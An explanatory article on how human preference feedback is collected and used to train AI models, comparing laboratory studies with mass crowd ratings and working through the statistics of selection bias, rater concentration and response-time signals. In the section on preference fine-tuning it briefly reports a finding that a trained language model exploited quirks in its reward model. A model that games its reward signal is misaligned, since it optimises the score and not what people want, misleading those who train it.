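# Laboratory studies and large-scale ratings as sources of human feedback for AI alignment

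## Two ways of collecting human feedback

Human feedback, in the training of AI systems, means people's judgements of what a model produces, for example that one answer is better than another, that a reply deserves a thumbs-down, or that a summary misses the point. AI developers collect these judgements for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and wishes. A language model (a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word) learns from vast quantities of human writing, which includes both good and bad advice, and common misconceptions as well as their corrections. Developers have no formula for the answers people would approve of, so they ask people to judge what the model produces.

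Researchers can collect human feedback in two ways. In-depth feedback comes from a few people under controlled conditions, often in a behavioural research laboratory. The researchers record how long each judgement took, what reasons the person gave, and whether the same person judges the same way a few days later. At-scale feedback consists of very large numbers of short judgements, such as clicks or choices between two answers, whether from many people or few. Either source can bias the values a model learns. Some researchers now combine them, using a small set of items that people have judged both quickly and carefully (a calibration subset) to correct the larger collection.

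### How a choice becomes training data

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure before proposing a simpler one. The developer takes a language model already trained on good example answers, has it write two answers to the same prompt, and shows both to a person, who picks one. The developer then uses many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. The reward model is usually an altered copy of the language model that outputs a single score for each answer. In the next step, preference fine-tuning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

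Developers ask for comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But the chosen answer is only the better of the two, as Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and both may be wrong.

The scores come out of the picks by way of the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden strength, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Lambert gives two equivalent forms:

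$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *p* is the strength and *r*, its logarithm, is the score. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, about 88%. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, because only the difference between scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the model scores one answer two points higher, the penalty is 0.13 if the person chose that answer and 2.13 if they rejected it.

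The formula includes a score for each answer but no term for the rater. Suppose 70% of raters firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. The reward model learns to score A about 0.85 points higher, exactly as it would if every rater leaned mildly towards A and picked B three times in ten. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists tone, format, length, the rater's culture and the rating interface as other influences combined in the same number.

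During preference fine-tuning, the developer usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that people judged. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic tested this limit. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one of the two. Up to about 150,000 training samples, the scores from both reward models showed similar progress. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks in that reward model's half of the data.

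Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, does without the separate reward model. The penalised target has a known best solution, in which each answer's original probability grows or shrinks according to its score. Read backwards, that solution expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

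The ratio compares how likely the model in training is to write answer *y* with how likely the starting model was, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the last term cancels, and the developer can fit the language model to the picks directly. This also removes reinforcement learning and, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), makes the work considerably less complex. It doesn't improve the quality of the picks. Both training methods use the same recorded choices and the same formula, so a bias in who chose, or in how they chose, can enter the language model through either method.

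### A session and a task side by side

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a project on simulating individual evaluators, 21 people each judged 100 items about harmlessness and 100 about helpfulness. They took 56 to 57 seconds on average to make each choice, while the interface logged their behaviour. Afterwards they explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of the responses and why they decided as they did. Explaining took about five times as long as choosing, for a total of roughly six minutes per item.

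The dataset collected by Bai and colleagues is the classic example of large-scale feedback. Workers from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and from the freelancing site Upwork chatted with a model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one, or the more harmful one when the task was to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice, but the researchers used these ratings only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally.

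| | In-depth session | At-scale task |
|---|---|---|
| Example | *PERSONAJUDGE* | Bai and colleagues |
| Who takes part | 21 evaluators | Crowd workers, most of the data coming from MTurk |
| What they do | Choose, then explain the choice aloud | Chat, then choose between two replies at each turn |
| Time per judgement | About six minutes | Roughly one minute, if the choice stage of the in-depth session is a guide |
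| Record of each judgement | Choice, spoken reasons, behaviour in the interface | Choice and its strength |
| Number of judgements | 2,100 in each of two datasets | About 160,000 |

At these speeds, people would need about 2,500 hours to make 160,000 choices without giving reasons, and more than 15,000 hours if they also explained each choice aloud. Collecting only clicks therefore saves money. Many commercial interfaces collect even less than a comparison, just a thumbs up or down on one reply.

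Speed depends on the material too. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), participants needed about 11 seconds to compare two paintings, compared with 27 to rate one directly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) allowed evaluators of legal work up to 20 minutes per evaluation, and some of the files ran to more than 100 pages. Under its instructions, participants could not declare a tie and had to go with a slight preference even when the choice felt like a coin toss. A slow, expert judgement may therefore still produce only a single forced choice.

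### Richness and representativeness

Human feedback datasets differ in two separate properties, signal richness and representativeness. Signal richness is how much one act of feedback reveals about what the person values, how strongly and why. Representativeness is how closely the judgements of the people who gave feedback match those the target population would make, where the target population is the people whose values the model is meant to reflect. People often conflate the two properties by treating "small and careful" and "large and diverse" as the only options. A dataset can have either property without the other, and a large number of judgements guarantees neither.

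*PERSONAJUDGE* collects a great deal of information about each evaluator through six minutes of choice and explanation, but its 21 evaluators cannot represent a country, let alone everyone who uses a chatbot.

The Anthropic dataset is large, but most of its feedback came from a few people. Bai and colleagues deliberately chose a larger dataset with less intensive checking, hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make it about as worthwhile for the effort as a smaller, more intensively checked one. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) later stressed in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that just 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. If that share held throughout the project, those 20 people averaged over 6,000 comparisons each.

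A collection of feedback can also be both fairly rich and broad. For example, PRISM gathered the preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries and linked them to a questionnaire about each person (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*).

Kirk and colleagues warn that the nuances in fine-grained feedback might make bias worse when the sample is unrepresentative. This is plausible, because the more faithfully a model learns the tastes of twenty people, the more it applies their peculiarities to everyone else. However, they present this as a possibility, not a measured effect.

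### Three ways to be wrong

Selection error arises when the people who give feedback differ from the target population. Suppose a town library wants to know what share of residents would like it to open on Sundays, and the staff ask whoever comes in on a Tuesday morning. Most of those visitors are retired or at home with small children, so the survey largely misses people with weekday jobs, who would gain most from Sunday opening.

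One visitor, in a hurry, says yes because it is the quick and friendly answer. She would have said no if she had thought about the weekday hours that the library would cut to pay for the proposal. This is measurement error, meaning that the recorded judgement differs from the one the person would hold after careful thought.

The library could avoid both problems by drawing ten residents by lot from the town register and giving each of them half an hour to think. Seven might say yes even though the town as a whole is evenly divided. This difference is sampling error, which is due to chance. A sample of ten would be off by at least that much, in one direction or the other, about one time in three, while a sample of a thousand almost never would. Sampling error shrinks as more independent people answer, but a thousand Tuesday-morning visitors would still not be representative of the town.

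All three occur in feedback for AI. Anthropic's split-half test could reveal chance patterns in the data, but it could not detect a bias shared by the whole pool of workers, because both halves came from that pool.

Measurement error is easy to find in the same dataset. Yeh and colleagues re-examined part of it and found a user who liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other suggestions. The original worker chose the reply that kept discussing board games over the one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. In other cases, both replies gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in an exam, but the worker had to pick one because the interface had no "both are bad" button. The reward model is then trained on that choice as a preference like any other.

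People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59%, not far above chance, when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small group, but the pattern suggests that strength of preference, which most training discards, could help identify which choices to trust.

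Disagreement between people is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons. This could happen if the workers were careless, which would be measurement error, or if they were careful but wanted different things from an assistant than the researchers did. Such a real difference between the groups becomes selection error if the model is meant to serve people who resemble neither. When Yeh and colleagues examined cases where their own annotators disagreed, they traced most of the disagreement to the subjectivity of the question, different criteria, or different thresholds for the same criterion, and little of it to outright mistakes. Deleting disagreements to clean such data would therefore remove some of the information about values that the developer set out to collect.

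### How few people the early studies asked

Before large language models, researchers seldom asked people for feedback directly because it was slow and expensive to collect, according to Kirk and colleagues' review of 95 papers up to February 2023. Most teams instead inferred approval from the mood or length of a user's reply, or simulated it by measuring how close a machine translation came to an existing human one. Direct comparisons by crowd workers became the norm only with later models.

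In most of the papers, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model. Five people gave half of the feedback in a 2021 project by Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI, an even higher concentration than in the Anthropic dataset. The workers were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, between 25 and 34 years old, with master's degrees. Of the 50 papers that used human feedback to steer large language models, only nine documented their workforce well, for instance with a demographic breakdown. Outsiders can hardly estimate the selection error in the other 41.

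Budgets have grown a good deal since then. According to Lambert, professional workforces hired through specialist vendors now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and even a smaller contract may cost around half a million dollars. But as of 2026, he writes, no open model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to produce it. AI systems now supply part of the feedback for the latest models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much still comes from people.

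### The case for studying the judges

In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that the field has neglected the human side of alignment. The group is associated with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They write that human judgements enter at every stage, because people curate training data, state preferences, audit finished systems and oversee them at work. Yet they find the cognitive and social properties of these judgements "strikingly under-examined".

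They name five bottlenecks that hold human supervision back:

- judgements are biased and shift with the context in which people make them
- values are plural, and people dispute them
- people can pay attention to only so much, and get through only so many cases
- people have trouble with counterfactuals, that is, with working out what would have happened had the system acted otherwise
- raters often do not know enough about a subject to check the answer

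Most of these are sources of measurement error. Plural values are different, because even a perfectly careful rater represents only some people's values, and the choice of raters determines the outcome. Limited attention forces a trade-off between in-depth and at-scale feedback, because in an hour a person can give about ten judgements with explanations or about sixty without.

Psychologists have studied several of the distortions for decades. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a companion workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions context effects, in which an irrelevant third option changes the preference between two others; anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it; and satisficing, in which a person stops looking once something seems good enough. Researchers have rarely tested how these affect people's judgements of open-ended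 text. AISI funds such work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but Kirk and colleagues' finding that documentation is thin supports it independently.

AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda proposes experiments based on this complaint. They would test whether developers should give more weight to choices that raters feel sure of, whether raters judge better after discussing a case with one another, and whether more time to reflect helps or hurts overall, given that slower raters produce fewer judgements. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in principle discover. This assumption suits computer code, which either works or fails, but it suits a question such as how blunt an assistant should be with a grieving user much less well, because careful people may still disagree however long they think.

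## Statistical theory: why more raters do not remove selection error

When careful people disagree, the average of their judgements depends on who they are. A developer wants the average for the whole target population but only has the average for the people who answered. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the difference between the two, which explains why adding a million raters can leave the error almost unchanged.

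### An exact formula for the error

Suppose the town with the library has 100,000 residents, evenly divided over Sunday opening. On Tuesday morning 1,000 of them answer the survey and 400 say yes, so the result is 10 points too low. We can trace this error using two numbers for each resident. *G* is the answer the person would give, 1 for yes and 0 for no. *R* is 1 if the library recorded that person's answer and 0 otherwise. The average of *R* over the whole town is *f*, the share of residents who answered, here 1%.

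The product *RG* equals 1 only for residents who both answered and said yes. Its average over the town is 400 in 100,000, or 0.004, and dividing by *f* gives the survey's result of 0.4. Writing E for an average over the whole population, the error of the survey is therefore

$$\frac{E(RG)}{E(R)} - E(G) = \frac{E(RG) - E(R)\,E(G)}{E(R)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}$$

The covariance on the right measures how far answering and the answer go together. Any covariance equals a correlation, ρ, multiplied by the two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). Since *R* takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Putting this in, and writing σ for the spread of the answers, gives Meng's identity:

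$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

For the library, σ is 0.5 and the middle factor is 9.95, so ρ must be about −0.02. The response rate was 0.8% among supporters of Sunday opening and 1.2% among opponents. This correlation would be too small to see on a chart, but it shifts the result by 10 points.

If everyone agrees, σ is zero and one respondent is enough. The middle factor falls slowly as more of the population answers, from about 10 at 1% to 3 at 10% and 1 at half, and reaches zero when everyone answers. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, however people came to be in it. It assumes that the recorded answers are true, so the hurried visitor's careless yes is a further error that the formula leaves out.

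Drawing names by lot keeps ρ very small, though not exactly zero. Meng shows that the average of ρ² under simple random sampling is 1/(N−1), where *N* is the size of the population. A typical ρ is then about 0.003 in the town and 0.00007 among the 231 million eligible voters of the United States in 2016. Because ρ shrinks as the population grows, a random sample of 1,000 people describes a country about as accurately as a town. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ need not be this small or shrink as the population grows.

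### What a self-selected sample is worth

A simple random sample of *n* people has an average squared error of about σ²/n, provided that it covers only a small part of the population. Squaring Meng's identity gives ρ² × (1−f)/f × σ². Setting the two equal, σ² cancels, and the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}$$

The library's 1,000 visitors give an estimate only as accurate as a random sample of 25 residents would. The number of respondents appears in the formula only through *f*, the share of the population they make up. In one of Meng's examples, half of all eligible American voters (about 115 million people) respond, and ρ is 0.05. Their answers give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400 voters would.

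His main case is the 2016 presidential election. He roughly guesses that all the polls of the final weeks together reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. He puts ρ at about −0.005 for Trump's supporters, so the effective sample size, 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), is again about 400. In a tied race, this ρ corresponds to a slight difference in response rates, 0.95% for Trump's supporters and 1.05% for everyone else. The pooled polls would then have shown Trump at 47.5%. Their conventional margin of error would have been below a tenth of a point, but a margin of about five points would have been appropriate.

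Nobody can calculate ρ from a sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people who did not answer. Meng estimated it by comparing each state's election results, which show how the whole population of voters voted, with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey. The pool of 2.3 million respondents is hypothetical, but its ρ is based on this comparison.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the calculation with 60,000 respondents to the same survey in 2024 and found that the pattern persisted, with a ρ of −0.0030 for Trump after allowing for turnout, compared with Meng's −0.0045. The 4,222 respondents in Texas gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of 19 voters, and the 85 in Vermont matched a random sample of 12, because the survey reached a roughly similar share of each state. These two effective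 sample sizes include respondents who did not go on to vote, so some of the loss is due to turnout rather than reluctance to answer pollsters.

### A million raters out of 1.2 billion users

The same arithmetic applies to feedback on a chatbot. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose one million of them rate replies, so *f* is 1/1,200, and assume a ρ of 0.005, the size Meng found for voters. The million raters would then give an estimate about as accurate as one from 33 users drawn at random.

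This value of ρ is an assumption. The true value for feedback data is unknown, because there is no equivalent of an election to show what all users would have preferred. The result depends heavily on ρ, as the table shows for a question that splits users evenly, such as whether the blunter of two replies is better.

| Assumed ρ | How much likelier one side is to rate | Error | Random users the million raters are worth |
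|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4% | 0.9 points | about 3,300 |
| 0.001 | 7% | 1.7 points | about 830 |
| 0.005 | 42% | 8.7 points | 33 |
| 0.01 | about twice as likely | 17 points | 8 |

A ρ of 0.005 implies much stronger self-selection here than in the election, where one side was only about 10% more likely to answer. If the difference here were also 10%, the million raters would be about as informative as 400 random users. The 42% gap implied by a ρ of 0.005 seems plausible for a button that fewer than one user in a thousand presses, but this is a guess.

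A reward model fits scores rather than simply taking averages, but for a single pair of replies, the selection error carries over directly into the scores. If 58.7% of raters pick the blunter reply while users as a whole are indifferent, the Bradley–Terry formula puts that reply 0.35 points ahead. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) similarly uses Meng's identity to explain why adding data in machine learning can make results worse.

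### A test against official records

Researchers can rarely check such calculations, because they seldom know what the people who did not respond would have said. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted first doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys of adults between January and May 2021.

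| Survey | Responses | How people came to take part | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Invitation in the Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Text message or email from the Census Bureau | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Standing panel, recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

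In April, the quarter of a million weekly responses to the Facebook survey gave less information than 10 random responses would have. The survey's conventional margin of error was too narrow to be visible on the team's chart. The Axios–Ipsos margins were far wider and included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The CDC's count is imperfect, but even if it is off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was still at least 14 points too high.

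Education explains part of the error. People with no more than a high-school education were less likely to have had a dose, and they made up 39% of adults but only 21% of the Facebook survey's weighted sample. Education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau gave extra weight to these under-represented groups and its survey was still off by 14 points.

Small size does not explain the Axios–Ipsos survey's accuracy, since two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the team checked also missed the CDC's figure. Ipsos had recruited its panel from random addresses, supplied tablets to people without internet access, and got answers from about half of the members it invited. Recruiting this way limited the number of people who could select themselves in or out. Selection error, measured in units of ordinary sampling error, is ρ times the square root of that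 number. At best, the number for Axios–Ipsos was the roughly 2,000 panel members invited, which gives a square root of about 45, compared with about 16,000 for the country's 255 million adults.

Random recruitment does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) compared two surveys in India. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by 39 percentage points, and its 25,000 weekly responses were about as informative as a simple random sample of 2 people. A telephone survey that used random sampling to reach 2,700 people did better, but it overestimated vaccination by 16 points and was about as informative as a simple random sample of 9.

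### What the vaccine surveys leave open

Reinhart and Tibshirani belong to the group that ran the Facebook survey in the United States. In *Big data, big problems* (2021), they accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but dispute the conclusions drawn from that.

One of their objections is that Bradley and colleagues calculated ρ from the total error, so it includes measurement error as well as the effect of selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone in a perfectly random sample claims to have had the vaccine. The calculation would give a large ρ even though nobody had selected themselves. The real surveys also differed in wording. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" among the options, which may have made it easier to avoid a false yes. Nobody had tested both wordings on the same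 population, so the share of the 17 points that came from measurement error remains unknown. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their ρ includes such errors and treat it as a general index of data quality.

Another objection is that ρ changes with the question, even if people's habits of answering stay the same. Suppose half of a population is four times as likely as the other half to answer a survey, and twice as likely to have had a vaccine dose. When 15% of the population has had a dose, the survey estimate is 18%, and when 75% has, the estimate is 90%. Similarly, a pool of raters could match users closely on whether a reply is polite but poorly on whether it is too cautious. A developer who found the pool accurate on one question could not assume it was accurate on another.

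Their most practical objection is that the survey's purpose was to spot changes and compare places. For ranking the states by vaccination rate on 27 March, close to the date when it performed worst, the survey did as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people. Yang and colleagues found that the typical weekly sample in the American data was as accurate as a random sample of about 15 people for estimating how many adults had had a first dose, but as accurate as one of about 10,000 for estimating the change since the week before. If the same people are over-represented in both weeks, most of the bias cancels.

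Bradley and colleagues reply that the Facebook survey also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. Both sides can be right, because the median error in the weekly change was small, at 0.7 points, but an error of that size in the same direction every week would add up to about 10 points over the 14 weeks of the comparison. Ratings from a self-selected pool may therefore be a fair guide to whether users prefer this month's model to last month's, as long as the pool stays the same, but they are a much worse guide to what users want overall.

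### Does bias compound or persist?

Bradley and colleagues wrote that small biases are "compounded as sample size increases". Other statisticians objected to the word "compounded" because the Facebook survey would have been just as biased if it had invited fewer people in the same way.

The critics are right about the error itself. If users who like blunt replies remain 42% more likely to rate, the result is 8.7 points off whether there are a thousand raters, a million or ten million. The middle factor in Meng's identity shrinks as *f* grows. But if people's habits of answering stay the same, ρ grows enough to offset this, from 0.005 with one million raters to about 0.016 with ten million, so the effective sample size stays at 33.

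The margin of error, however, keeps shrinking around the wrong number. With 100 such raters it is about 10 points either way, and the range includes the true even split a little under 60% of the time. With 10,000 raters the margin is one point, and the range almost never includes the true split. Meng's summary is "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Bias does become a larger part of the total error as the chance part shrinks, and Bradley's team has defended the word "compounded" in that sense, but "persists" is clearer.

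### The same test for small studies

A small study has a lot of sampling error. If 75 randomly chosen users judge a pair of replies and 60% prefer the blunter one, the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 71%, so users could still be evenly divided.

Most laboratories do not draw their participants at random from the target population. Suppose all 75 participants are students at one university, where 65% of students (an invented figure) prefer the blunter reply, while users as a whole are split evenly. The selection error is then 15 points, nearly twice that of the million self-selected raters with a ρ of 0.005. Counting both selection and sampling error, the estimate from the 75 students is about as accurate as one from 10 randomly chosen users. Recruiting 7,500 students from the same university would raise that number only to 11. The small study's one statistical advantage is that its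 wide margin of error gives some warning that the estimate may be off, but the range would still include the true even split only about one time in five.

A random sample of 75 users, all of whom agreed to take part, would give a better estimate than either the students or the million raters. Getting everyone to agree is the hard part, as the telephone survey in India suggests. In-depth laboratory sessions can reduce measurement error, which Meng's identity leaves out, but they do not reduce selection error.

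### Many ratings from few people

The analysis so far assumes that each person answers once, but 20 people gave most of Anthropic's ratings. One person's ratings are not independent, because somebody who likes short answers will favor them repeatedly.

Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss with the design effect, a term Meng takes from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook. It is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Let each rater give *m* ratings, and let *r* be the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If the ratings were independent, the variance of one person's total would be mσ². The correlation adds rσ² for each of the m(m−1) ordered pairs of ratings, which makes mσ² × [1 + (m−1)r]. Dividing by the independent case leaves

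$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\,r$$

If 20 raters give 2,000 ratings each and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is about 201, so the 40,000 ratings are worth about 200 ratings from 200 different people. The first 100 ratings from each rater are already worth about 183, and the remaining 38,000 add only about 16. More ratings from the same 20 people could never raise the total above 200, which is the number of raters divided by *r*. If 2,000 people gave 20 ratings each, the 40,000 ratings would be worth about 13,800.

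The value of *r* is again an illustration. For a yes-or-no judgement that divides people evenly, an *r* of 0.1 means that a rater's share of yes answers is typically about 16 points above or below the average. If raters were more alike and *r* were 0.02, the 40,000 ratings would carry as much information as nearly 1,000 independent ratings.

The other ratings are still useful because each may cover a new prompt, and a reward model must be trained on many prompts. But the model learns only the preferences of the same 20 people. The figure of 200 also assumes that these people were drawn at random from the target population. If they all came from one online work marketplace, there is selection error as well.

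## What a single choice leaves out, and what richer signals add

Even if a developer got one honest choice from every user, the choices could still favour the wrong answer, because each one shows which reply a person prefers but not how much the difference matters to them.

Imagine that someone asks a chatbot how to tell their family about a serious diagnosis. Reply A opens with a gentle joke and reply B does not. Six users in ten find A slightly more pleasant, so A is worth +1 to them compared with B. The other four find the joke hurtful, and for them A is worth −3. A wins the vote by 60% to 40%, but the average benefit of showing A rather than B is

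$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-3) = -0.6$$

Users as a whole would be better off with B, and collecting more votes would only make the developer surer of the 60%.

This sum assumes that a point means the same to everyone and that the total is what counts. Some people would reject this and defend A on the principle of one person, one vote. That position is reasonable, but a developer who collects only anonymous, one-off choices adopts it by default, because those choices are all the data contain.

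### Different populations, identical votes

Several populations would produce the same 60% for A. The table assumes that people with a settled preference always choose accordingly.

| Population | Votes for A | Average benefit of A | How often a person repeats their choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% mildly prefer A (+1), 40% strongly prefer B (−3) | 60% | −0.6 | Always |
| 60% strongly prefer A (+3), 40% mildly prefer B (−1) | 60% | +1.4 | Always |
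| Everyone leans slightly towards A (+0.4) and picks it six times in ten | 60% | +0.4 | 52% of the time |

Asking the same people twice would expose the undecided population, but it would not show which side of a divided population cares more. To learn that, the developer needs to ask people how strong their preference is, or the reasons for it. If one side said "The joke made me feel stupid" and the other said "B is a bit dry", their reasons would suggest that the first side has more at stake.

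Repeated choices also give some information about how strong a preference is, because people choose less consistently when their preference is weak. The slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out when testing their models.

The problem persists when there are many answers to rank. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, explain that a reward model trained on pooled choices converges to a kind of Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often it beats the others, and not to the average benefit. They cite a bound by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on the damage this can do. Divide the best average benefit available by the average benefit of the answer that the method picks. In the worst case, even with unlimited choices, this ratio is at least

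$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The bound is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. More reliable choosers make the worst case worse, because fewer slips mean fewer clues about who cares.

### Asking people how much they care

The strength of a preference matters even if the developer wants to satisfy only one person. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine two models answering three prompts. The first model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. The second has slightly better style on the other two, worth 0.2 each, so it wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method can always find the best model from such wins alone.

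The Bradley–Terry formula infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose one reply over another, but this frequency does not measure how much better the chosen reply is. Nearly everyone would pick a reply without an obvious spelling mistake over the same reply with one, and nearly everyone would pick safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the formula would give both pairs the same large gap in scores. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, which leaves no frequency to measure.

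Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five people how much of a fixed, hypothetical budget they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgements. One person would pay 6.34 to replace a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, but only 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family". A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a 56% smaller squared error than a model trained on choices. The first model had the advantage of being trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, but it could not have done so much better if the amounts had been noise.

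Five people represent hardly anyone. The method also divides each person's amounts by the spread of those amounts, so a generous or wealthy rater does not dominate. This treats everyone as caring equally overall. If the people hurt by the joke have more at stake in every conversation about illness, the adjustment removes part of the difference the developer wanted to measure.

### How time reveals strength

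People usually decide faster when they have a clear favourite. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person weighing A against B keeps a running tally of impressions. The tally starts at zero, rises with impressions that favour A and falls with those that favour B. Its average speed, the drift *v*, represents the strength of the preference, and random noise makes it fluctuate. The person chooses A when the tally reaches an upper boundary, +*a*, and B when it reaches −*a*. A cautious person has a high *a* and waits for more evidence.

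Let *Y* be +1 if the person chooses A and −1 if they choose B, and let *T* be the time they take. The noise pushes up as much as down, so the average position of the tally at the moment of choice is the drift multiplied by the average time, *v* × E(*T*). But at that moment the tally always stands at +*a* or −*a*, which is *a* times *Y*, so its average position is also *a* × E(*Y*). Setting the two equal gives

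$$\frac{E(Y)}{E(T)} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Mean choice divided by mean time is therefore drift over boundary, or *v/a*. The probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−2av)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a score gap of 2*av*. From choices alone, the developer can learn only the product *av*, so a cautious person with a weak preference can make the same choices as a hasty person with a strong one. Response times let the developer calculate *v/a* as well, and multiplying it by *av* gives *v*².

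Times are most useful when preferences are strong. With the boundary at 1, the model predicts the following, in arbitrary units of time.

| Strength *v* | Share choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When strength increases from 2 to 3, the share choosing A rises by less than two percentage points, which would take hundreds of choices to detect. The average time to choose falls by almost a third.

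### Learning from one choice and one time

A training set normally has only one choice and one response time for each pair, so a developer can't compute averages for individual pairs. The developer has to train one model to predict the typical response time for a pair, then use that prediction to learn the strength of the preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a method that tolerates errors in the prediction.

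With the boundary at 1, the derivation above implies that *Y* should on average equal strength times typical time. The obvious approach is to choose the strength *r* that makes (*Y* − *rt*)² small, where *t* is the predicted time. If *t* is 10% too high, *r* comes out 9% too low. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise

$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

where *r̃* is a rough first estimate of strength from the choices alone. The extra term uses the actual time *T* to correct the prediction. Working through the averages, the remaining error is

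$$\frac{(\text{error in } t) \times (\text{error in } \tilde r)}{t}$$

If both inputs are 10% too high, the result is less than 1% off.

In theory, for simple linear scores, the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the true scores, while the new method's error grows only polynomially. Simulations with 2,000 pairs showed a similar pattern. As the boundary rose from 0.5 to 2.5 and choices became more predictable, the squared error from choices alone grew from 13.1 to 20.2, while the robust method's error rose only from 9.3 to 10.1. The robust method was little better than the obvious one at picking the better item in a new pair, but both did better than choices alone.

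Sawarni and colleagues also tested the method on a collection of about 500,000 generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows how well the method works if people decide as the model assumes, but not whether they do so when comparing images.

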